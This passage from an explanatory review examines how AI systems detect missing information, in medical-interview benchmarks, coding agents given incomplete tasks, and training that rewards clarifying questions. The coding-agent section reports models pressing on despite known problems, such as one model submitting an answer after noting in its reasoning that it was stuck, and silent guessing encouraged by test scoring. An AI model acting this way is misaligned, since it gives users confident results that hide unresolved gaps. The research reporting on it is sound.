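P(gallstones | no) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72) ≈ 0.05

The best choice is now to scan patients who say yes and send home those who say no. This is still the wrong choice for the 8% of all patients who have indigestion but say yes and the 4% who have gallstones but say no, so the expected loss is 0.08 × 20 + 0.04 × 100 = 5.6. The expected loss without the answer was 16, so the answer is worth 16 − 5.6 = 10.4 units. If asking takes one unit of the doctor's time, the question is worth 9.4 units.

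If missing the serious disease did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, asking the same question would be useless, because the doctor should scan the patient whatever the answer. Even after a "no", sending the patient home would do about 53 units of harm on average, compared with about 19 for scanning.

Many AI systems use a simpler standard, information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis. *MedClarify* (2026) chooses follow-up questions with a version of it, and *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) uses it unmodified. Information gain requires no figures for harm, but it is the same in both situations above, where the question about the ribs removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty.

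The doctor in this example learned by asking that the cue was absent. If the doctor doesn't ask, the patient's silence about the ribs is weaker evidence, because patients often don't know what is relevant. If half of patients with such pain would mention it unprompted, silence lowers the probability of gallstones only to about 14%, compared with 5% after an explicit "no". A model that treats every unmentioned symptom as absent will be too confident.

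### Exam cases turned into interviews

In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would ask for the information they needed. They took multiple-choice medical exam questions, each with a paragraph about a patient, and showed the model only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with the question and the answer options. Another model played the patient and answered from the full record. At each turn, the model under test could ask a question or give its final answer.

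The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, were on average 11.3% less accurate, in relative terms, when they could ask questions than when they had to answer at once from the same opening facts. In most cases they asked nothing, and many of the questions they did ask were repetitive or had no answer in the record. When the researchers removed GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to 2.3 points above its score without questions. The model had obtained useful facts but had failed to use them when they were presented as a dialogue.

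The best version wrote out its reasons, rated its confidence on a five-point scale, and kept asking until the rating was high enough. It was 22.3% more accurate than the version that was simply free to ask, but it closed only 51.2% of the gap between answering from the opening facts and answering from the full record.

These models are now old, and newer ones wait longer before answering. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) still found that answering too early was the main cause of lost accuracy when models received a case in pieces. Some answered before they had any clinical information, but GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much more likely to wait, with guess rates of 5.9% and 3.7%.

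### Paying for each step

Exam questions are short, and their answer options hint at what matters. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested models and physicians without answer options on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, after which the model or physician could ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" model held the case file and disclosed a finding only in response to a specific request. Each visit, which could include several questions, cost $300, and tests cost roughly what an American health system charges.

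At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when someone requested a test that was not in the published case. The researchers found that this answer hinted that the request was off track, much as the lack of a lactate test suggests that no doctor was worried. So they had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
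| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's MAI-DxO method has one model play a panel of five doctors: one ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests that would tell them apart, one looks for contrary evidence, one objects to tests that aren't worth the money, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. With o3 and no budget limit, the cost savings were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not.

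One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues conclude that o3 alone seemed to order tests that fit its current hypotheses rather than tests that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on their reading of selected cases rather than on measurement.

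The physicians' 19.9% needs more caution. The 21 physicians were all generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and they worked on the 56 newest cases. They had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked. But they had no colleagues to consult, and the researchers barred them from search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the published cases are online. A generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The result shows that the models beat generalists working alone from memory on cases chosen for their difficulty. The benchmark also can't show how often a model would pursue a disease that isn't there, because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition.

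### Conversations with the end cut off

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies in realistic health conversations against criteria written by clinicians. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites its criteria on context awareness as a precedent for scoring whether a model requests missing information. Under that rubric, a model scores lower if it fails to ask an essential question, and it must avoid unnecessary questions to earn the top score.

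In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the results. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, so the score does not measure asking alone.

The results depended heavily on who graded them. By Afrasyab's own assessment, the deletion had removed clinically relevant information for 28 of the replies that clinicians also graded. LLM judges passed about 79% of these replies, while two independent clinicians passed 46% and 68%. As with the clinical notes, the LLM judges were poor at recognizing when something was missing. Many of the cuts also fell in the middle of a word, which makes a gap easier to notice than one left by a patient who didn't think to mention something.

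### What members of the public leave out

Researchers at Oxford led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi ran a randomized trial to see what happens when ordinary people supply the facts. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in Britain tried to identify the condition and choose what to do. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

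| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. They had the full scenario in front of them but had to decide which facts to pass on. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out other details, including where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the missing details would probably have pointed it to gallstones.

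By the same account, about half of the mistakes seemed to happen because users gave too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms. If that held throughout the trial, missing facts would explain roughly 30 of the 60 percentage points lost in identifying conditions. This estimate is rough because the researchers examined only about 30 conversations in detail. With a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. They also did not measure how many of the mistakes a good question would have prevented.

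The rest of the loss had other causes. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and that users struggled to tell them apart. Even perfect questions from the model would not have solved that problem.

Two participants given the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" without saying how it began, and GPT-4o suggested rest in a dark room. Both mentioned neck trouble and sensitivity to light. Asking whether the headache had started suddenly would have taken one line of text. But missing a haemorrhage does so much harm that the right advice may have been to go to hospital whatever the answer, as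 in the example with 1,000 units.

Bean thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. OpenAI told reporters that its current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask one as the version in the trial. But asking more questions does not necessarily uncover the missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 reports of patient safety incidents that lacked a needed fact. The leading commercial models asked about one question per report. Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more about most reports, but recovered very few of the missing facts.

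### Newer models and real patients

The best evidence from real patients comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). A Google team randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. In one version, the user led the conversation. In the others, the chatbot interviewed the user before giving its final list of five possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if it included the diagnosis the user later reported from a clinician. Accuracy was on average 27.6% higher with the interviews.

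Because the researchers assigned users at random, the interview probably caused the improvement. The main weakness is that only 1,228 users, about 9%, reported a diagnosis. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, so that comparison does not show who interviews better.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview 100 patients before urgent-care appointments in Boston. The researchers could compare AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the final diagnosis for 98 patients. The list included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). Clinicians rated AMIE's questions about past illnesses inadequate in only two cases, and those about family history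 in four.

These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's conversation with the patient before making their diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The patients were also able to sit at a computer and type, and the clinic had already ruled out emergencies.

Simulated patients allow harder tests of newer models. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 333 cases written by clinicians, each with a list of topics the model must ask about and tests or other actions it must carry out. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases and covered 89.9% of the required topics, but it met every requirement in only 29.4% of cases. That figure is low mostly because the combined score is so strict. Opus 5 completed all the required actions in 44.1% of cases, so if the parts were independent,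 a typical case with four required topics would have about a 0.907 × 0.899⁴ × 0.441 ≈ 26% chance of passing. Missed actions lowered the combined score more than missed questions did.

Models still lose accuracy when they have to gather the facts of a difficult case themselves. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews that begin with one sentence. Every model tested was less accurate in the interview than when it received the full case, and much of the loss came from failing to ask the right questions. The simulation reveals when the original doctors did not perform a test, the kind of hint that Nori and colleagues removed, and without it the loss might have been even larger.

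Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in an interview, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because Fang and colleagues compared the interview with giving the model only the patient's intake information, so the interview added facts. Ravenda and colleagues compared it with giving the model everything, including test results, so the interview could only leave facts out.

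A model must also use the answers well, not just choose good questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models whose questions were about equally informative still differed substantially in accuracy, because some used the answers better. GPT-3.5 had also used answers poorly in the earlier *MediQ*.

### A checklist or a reaction?

A model could question patients well without noticing that anything was missing. Medical students learn to ask about the onset, location and severity of any pain, and a model can learn the same list from their textbooks. An expert who reacts to an absent cue instead asks because the working diagnosis led them to expect a sign that has not come up.

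For everyday complaints, a checklist seems to be enough. In the Fitbit study, the two versions based on standard medical questions were 77.5% accurate, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. That difference could easily be due to chance. KlinikeBench can't separate the two explanations, because a model gets credit for raising a required topic regardless of why it did so.

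Diagnosing difficult cases seems to require more than working through a checklist. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models were about half as accurate in simulated consultations as they were with a complete record, and asking more questions rarely helped. Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy, 42%, although it gathered only 14% of the structured information available. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, gathered 37% but was right only 36% of the time.

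However, a model can ask a well-aimed question without noticing that anything is missing. In the hand-sanitizer case, the panel was responding to the timing of the patient's symptoms, which it already knew. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model did notice an omission. It wrote that a patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned any history of liver disease or allergies, and then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. But liver disease and allergies are routine things to ask about, so a checklist could have produced the same question.

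There is some evidence that AMIE does not react to absent cues. It keeps a running list of likely diagnoses and of gaps in its information. Brodeur and colleagues found that its uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether or not its final list was right. If absent cues had made AMIE less certain of its wrong diagnoses, its uncertainty should have fallen less in those cases. But there were only ten such cases, and the patients may not have been able to supply the information that would have corrected it.

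A better test would vary what the model has reason to expect and keep the patient's silence the same. Suppose a patient has been vomiting since a meal and suspects the fish. In one version four people shared the fish, and in the other the patient ate alone. The patient doesn't mention anyone else being ill in either version. This omission is odd only in the first, because food poisoning should have affected the others too. A model that asks about other people's illness equally often in both versions is probably following a checklist. If it asks in 60% of the shared meals and 10% of the solitary ones, it is responding to the expectation that others who ate the fish would be ill.

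The model may simply have learned a longer checklist, with an entry for shared meals. To rule this out, the researchers could invent an expectation. They might tell the model early on that a fictional medicine always turns urine green within a day. Much later, a patient who has supposedly taken it for a week describes their urine in some detail but doesn't mention the colour. No textbook covers this medicine, so a model that asked about the colour, or whether the patient was really taking the medicine, would have had to work out for itself what was missing. The researchers would also need patients taking a medicine with no such effect, to measure the false-alarm rate.

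## Coding agents given incomplete instructions, and attempts to train models to ask

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs programs until it has finished a task. A medical chatbot can usually get a missing fact only from the patient, but a coding agent may also find it in the code. When a task is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something needed to do it as intended, the agent can search, ask or guess.

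One such task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Some software writes dates with a two-digit year, and Django has to work out the century. Its code read 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999, and anything lower as 2000 to 2069. Under the web standard, a date that appears to be more than 50 years in the future should be read as a past date. In 2025, "74" should therefore mean 2074, which is 49 years ahead, but the old code would read it as 1974.

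Suppose a bug report says only that Django handles two-digit years wrongly. Searching the code will reveal the cutoff of 70 but not the rule the user has in mind, which an agent can learn at once by asking which year "74" should mean. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Qwen 3 Coder handled a shortened report with nobody to ask. It recalled several conventions from memory, including a fixed cutoff of 69 and a moving 50-year window, and assumed that the cutoff of 70 was the problem. Its fix turned out to be right, but if it had chosen the cutoff of 69, "74" would still have meant 1974.

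The tests scored this guess the same as they would have scored a fix based on the user's answer. The real fix may also have been in the model's training data, since Django's code is public.

### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issue reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each fix. Human reviewers had judged these reports complete. GPT-4o then summarized each one, describing the general problem but leaving out the details needed to solve it.

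In one experiment, agents received either the full report or the summary and could put questions to a simulated user. One prompt told them to ask when something was unclear, and another stressed that their success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often they asked.

| Model | Neutral prompt, details missing | Neutral prompt, report complete | Strong prompt, details missing | Strong prompt, report complete |
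|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, so it only lowered the threshold for asking. Claude Sonnet 4 got better both at asking when information was missing and at not asking when it wasn't, which a change of threshold can't explain. But this result may overstate its ability to notice missing information. The average summary contained only about 18% of the words in the full report, so an agent could have done well by noticing that a summary was short and vague. Incomplete reports from real users tend to include more code and error messages, which probably makes their gaps harder to spot.

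In a second experiment, the agents had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages are relative to each agent's score with full reports, not to the performance it lost. For example, an agent that solves 50 problems with full reports, 30 with summaries and 40 with summaries and questions reaches 80% of its full score but recovers only half of what it lost.

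The better agents, the Claude Sonnet models, usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average but got only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Even when the user told Qwen which files to change, it often still searched for them. Deepseek-v2 asked about details of the code that the user was unlikely to know.

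### Gaps that appear only after work begins

Programmers often discover halfway through a job that a fact is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such discoveries, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, which may be missing facts, ambiguities or contradictions. One query has to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but no file defines "quick". The agent has to look at the recorded times and realize that it is missing a limit, such as 25 seconds.

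Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. As with the sum about James's sprints, trying to do the task reveals what information is missing.

The table shows the results for the database tasks. A model was counted as solving a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and it normally had to resolve every gap to succeed.

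| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

In software engineering, the same models solved 67% to 85% of the tasks when given all the facts, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing ones. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they can always fall back on a plausible default. If so, that knowledge worked against them, as experience can for experts who explain away an anomaly.

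Models sometimes went ahead despite clear signs of a problem. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience", even though the notes supplied with the task said that the column did not exist in the database. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer without resolving the problem, much as the reasoning models did with defective sums.

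Newer models do far better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex 4.3%. The top score was about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the April paper (Opus 4.6 has 38.3% instead of 24% across both kinds of task), so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

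A rough calculation suggests how many gaps the newer models resolve. Tasks have 3.8 gaps on average. If an agent resolved each gap with probability 0.78, independently, and made no other mistakes, its chance of solving a typical task at least once in three attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.78^3.8)³ ≈ 0.77

Claude Fable 5.2's true rate could well be higher than 78%, since some of its failures are probably ordinary programming errors.

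### Needless questions and silent guesses

Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so its success rates don't measure whether an agent would also ask needless questions when instructions are complete. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks with complete and incomplete instructions and counted the facts each model requested. On the easier tasks with complete instructions, GPT-6 Astra requested 0.2 facts on average and the other eight models requested none. When one fact was missing, Astra requested 1.0, GPT-5.5 requested 0.3, and the rest requested between 0.2 and 0.6. Needless questions were therefore rare, and most models asked too little when a fact was missing.

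The models asked for almost nothing in the harder tasks, which involved databases and many files. Some could not complete any of these tasks even with full instructions, so they may never have reached the point where the missing fact mattered. In 22.7% of the successes on the easier tasks under incomplete, cluttered or conflicting instructions, the agent relied on guesses or on evidence it had not fully checked.

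*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for someone else. Users left some of their requirements unsaid, mostly when they wanted the agent to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across the whole test, the models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

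Some of these questions were reasonable, since some users had asked to review the agent's work before it acted, and many questions simply sought their confirmation. But asking about missing information often didn't help. In information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% of the time when the original request stated the same requirements.

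*Ambig-DS* (2026) found that data-analysis agents asked more questions about both ambiguous and complete tasks when the prompt encouraged asking. Agents whose prompt discouraged questions silently chose an interpretation when they should have asked. Most of the needless questions were about style, information the agent already had, or requests outside the task.

Agents do much better when someone tells them to clarify a request first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test in 67% of the jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% on the questions and passed every test in 63% of the jobs. Current models can therefore interview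 a client well, but in this study their instructions told them to look for missing details.

### Why a test can reward guessing

SWE-bench runs an agent's code against a set of tests. A correct guess passes, while a wrong guess and "I don't know" both fail. An agent with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

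Developers want high scores on such tests and often train models with similar rewards. The remedy proposed in the same paper is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

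*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns this idea into a training reward that covers many thresholds at once. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and in one version the reward is:

R = v − (p − v)²

Here v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.04 if given with 20%. For any given answer, the model gets the highest average score by reporting the true probability that the answer is right.

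These schemes remove the incentive to answer when unsure, but they help only if missing information lowers the model's confidence. A model that assumes, without saying so, that James's sprints are 100 metres long may be 99% confident in its answer because that confidence reflects only the multiplication. Repeated penalties could lower its confidence on questions with missing information, but only if the training data included such questions.

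A penalty for wrong answers also teaches a model when to stop, which is different from teaching it to ask. If someone can supply the missing fact, asking can turn a likely failure into a success, so even ordinary right-or-wrong scoring rewards it. In SWE-bench, no one is available to answer questions, so training on similar tasks would not reward an agent for asking.

### Training on problems with facts removed

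The training methods below mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce how often models refused to answer by more than 80%. When they made unanswerable maths problems 10% of the training data, models substantially regained their tendency to refuse unanswerable questions, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. The improvement extended to other kinds of maths problems and to factual questions.

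Tong and colleagues turned their ranking of responses into a reward, to train models to do more than refuse. Their method has four steps:

1. A model splits a solvable problem into its conditions and maps which of them the answer depends on.
2. It removes or blurs one of those conditions.
3. It rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and a filter discards versions that still have a definite answer.
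4. The model in training responds, and a classifier assigns a reward: 1.0 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for a formula, 0.3 for declining, −0.3 for a stated assumption and −1.0 for an invented number.

This produced 120,000 incomplete problems. In the main experiment, about 30% of the training problems were incomplete, and the model got the usual reward for solving the rest. The table compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The first three columns give scores on incomplete problems, one from the researchers' own test and two from other groups' problem sets. GSM8K consists of solvable school problems.

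| What training rewarded | Own test | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 93.9% |
| Right answers and "I don't know" | 48.7 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 88.0% |
| Right answers, and asking or giving a formula | 51.7 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 91.5% |

Most of the gain came from the model learning not to invent an answer. Rewarding questions and formulas added a small further gain, and part of it comes from the scoring, which gives a question more points than a refusal. During training, the model learned to decline faster than it learned to ask questions or give formulas.

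The researchers did not report a false-alarm rate, but accuracy on solvable problems is a rough substitute, because refusing a solvable problem counts as a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on GSM8K and did not change on LiveBench, a broader test. But in shorter training runs, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 30% to 50% improved the score on incomplete problems from 43.8 to 53.2 and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90.1% to 82.1%, probably because the model became too ready to treat problems as incomplete.

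Nobody ever answered the model's questions in this experiment. It learned to write a question as its final response, not to use the reply.

### Judging a question by the reply it brings

A common way to train chatbots is to have people compare two responses and reward the one they prefer. This discourages clarifying questions, because a confident answer looks more helpful than a request for information. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead bases the preference on the answer the model gives after a simulated user replies to its question. Models trained this way did better at question answering than models trained on preferences for single responses, and could also learn when a question was unnecessary.

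Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking a useful question. They measure a question's usefulness by how much the user's reply increases the probability that a second, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain in log probability is ln(0.8) − ln(0.2) ≈ 1.39. A vague question that brings back nothing new produces a gain of roughly zero. A separate bonus or penalty depends on whether the original request was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking every time. They found that with prompts alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

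*CLEAT* (2026), another method for training agents to clarify requests, reports results for both vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones, and its decision to ask or not was right for 83.95% of all instructions. Because the overall figure is lower than the figure for vague instructions, the agent must have been right on fewer than 83.95% of the complete ones, which means it asked unnecessarily on more than 16% of them. Its decisions were still right more often than those of the other methods in the comparison, some of which asked roughly as often.

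Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen3-32B agent on tasks from their own benchmark, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each domain. The agent earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had asked about. If a task had four gaps and the agent asked five questions, three about different gaps and two irrelevant, it would get 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45 points.

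After training, the agent asked about more of the gaps in the test tasks, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it solved more of the tasks. Training on software engineering also improved its results on database queries, and vice versa, though by less. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the solve rate by more than three percentage points, and the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

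The reward encourages speculative questions. Without the final bonus, a question with probability p of targeting a gap has an expected reward of 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.25. Including the bonus for one gap in four lowers that threshold to about 0.15, so an agent could gain reward on average from questions that miss five times out of six. Because every task had at least three gaps, the agent never learned what to do when there was nothing to ask.

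*ALFA* (2025) focuses on the quality of questions, using clinical reasoning as its example. It breaks a good question into separate attributes, synthesizes training material for them, and trains the model to ask accordingly, rather than relying on a vague instruction such as "ask a follow-up question if needed". For example, "Do you have any other symptoms?" and "Did the headache start suddenly?" are both polite and easy to answer, but the second is much more useful to a doctor deciding whether to suspect a haemorrhage. Training on such differences can improve a model's questions, but it can't teach the model when to stop asking unless the training material also includes cases where the model already knows enough about the patient.

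*Asking What Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming, with a reward based on which facts affect whether a task succeeds and which questions users can answer. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests that those facts might be the desired behaviour for bug reports and the motivation for feature requests, which an agent could learn as a checklist.

### A general sense of gaps or a habit of asking

The transfer between database queries and software engineering is some of the best evidence that training can teach a general skill. Trinh and colleagues conclude that their agent learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than learning rules specific to one domain. The increase in relevant questions supports this conclusion, because an agent that had only learned to ask more often would probably have asked more irrelevant questions too.

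But the two domains had a lot in common. In both, the agent asked questions through the same tool, the same kind of annotators had created the gaps, and every task had several gaps. The agent could have done better in both by learning that this tool gives useful answers to specific questions about undefined terms. A stronger test would include some tasks with no missing information and have the agent ask another way, such as by emailing a colleague.

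Shi and colleagues' result goes further in one respect, because maths problems and factual questions have little in common. A model can't recognize an unanswerable factual question by looking for a missing number. However, the training taught models to refuse, so they may have become more cautious without learning to tell what is missing.

Other results suggest that what a model learns depends heavily on how the gaps in its training data were made. Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on an equal number of incomplete problems made with an existing method, which removes one link in the chain of reasoning. The model scored 15.4 on their test, compared with 51.7 after training on their own, more varied problems. If either set had taught a general sense of incompleteness, the difference should have been much smaller. GPT-5's uneven gains, which were large for missing charts but modest on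 AbstentionBench, support the same conclusion.

The software around a model also affects whether it asks questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With the standard settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks. When the researchers added a tool for asking questions and told the model that it must ask or fail, it asked nearly ten times as many questions and solved 53%. The best instructions they found for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%. Forbidding Claude to infer answers from the code worked better than ordering it to ask.

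GPT-5.5 must have been able to formulate most of the necessary questions before anyone changed its instructions. It lacked the tendency to ask them, which seems easier to instil than the ability to detect gaps. The evidence so far suggests that training has given models a useful habit of asking that carries over to similar tasks, and some ability to detect the kinds of gaps they have practised on.

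None of these experiments trained a model to notice an absent cue of the kind experts describe. The researchers removed facts that the model needed, so a model that tried to do the task properly would find that they were missing. By contrast, the Exocet commander could have prepared his crew for an attack without ever thinking about the other ships' silence.

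## What the cases share, and how the expert's skill could be tested in AI

The table compares the two cases about human experts with the six about AI systems. Each row gives one or two results that bear directly on noticing missing information.

| Case | What could reveal the gap | Instruction to look for it? | Result | False-alarm rate? | Human comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field studies of experts | Experience | No | Striking successes, no detection rate | No | Experts were the subjects |
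| Experiments on experts | Experience | None for radiologists, a warning for mechanics | About 60% of radiologists missed an absent collarbone; mechanics gave unlisted causes 21.5% of failures instead of 44.1% | No | Experts were the subjects |
| Hospital prediction | Past cases, for a fixed list of blanks | Yes, by design | Knowing which tests doctors had ordered raised a model's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849 (2025) | Yes, as part of the AUROC | No |
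| AbsenceBench | The original text | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71.2 (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet 81.1 (2026) | Only for lines in copies that had gaps | No |
| Clinical notes | The transcript | In some prompts | The fact-checking pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission (2026) | Yes, 2.7% | Only from other studies |
| Missing images and facts | What the task requires | Usually not | GPT-5 answered confidently about 9% of missing charts; DeepSeek R1 abstained on 16.5% of sums that lacked a number (2025) | For the sums (0.2%), not the charts | No |
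| Diagnosis by asking | Medical knowledge | Asking was part of the task | Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of required topics (2026) | Rarely | In some studies |
| Coding agents | What the task requires | In some prompts | Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7% on HiL-Bench (2026) | In some studies, not this one | No |

In most of the AI cases, the system has something that exposes the gap: an original, a transcript, a blank in a record, or a task that it can't complete as given. The field studies are about an expected event that didn't happen and that nobody had asked about. Klein and colleagues saw a similar limitation in laboratory research on people, because controlled studies often give participants the problem to solve, so they don't have to discover that there is one.

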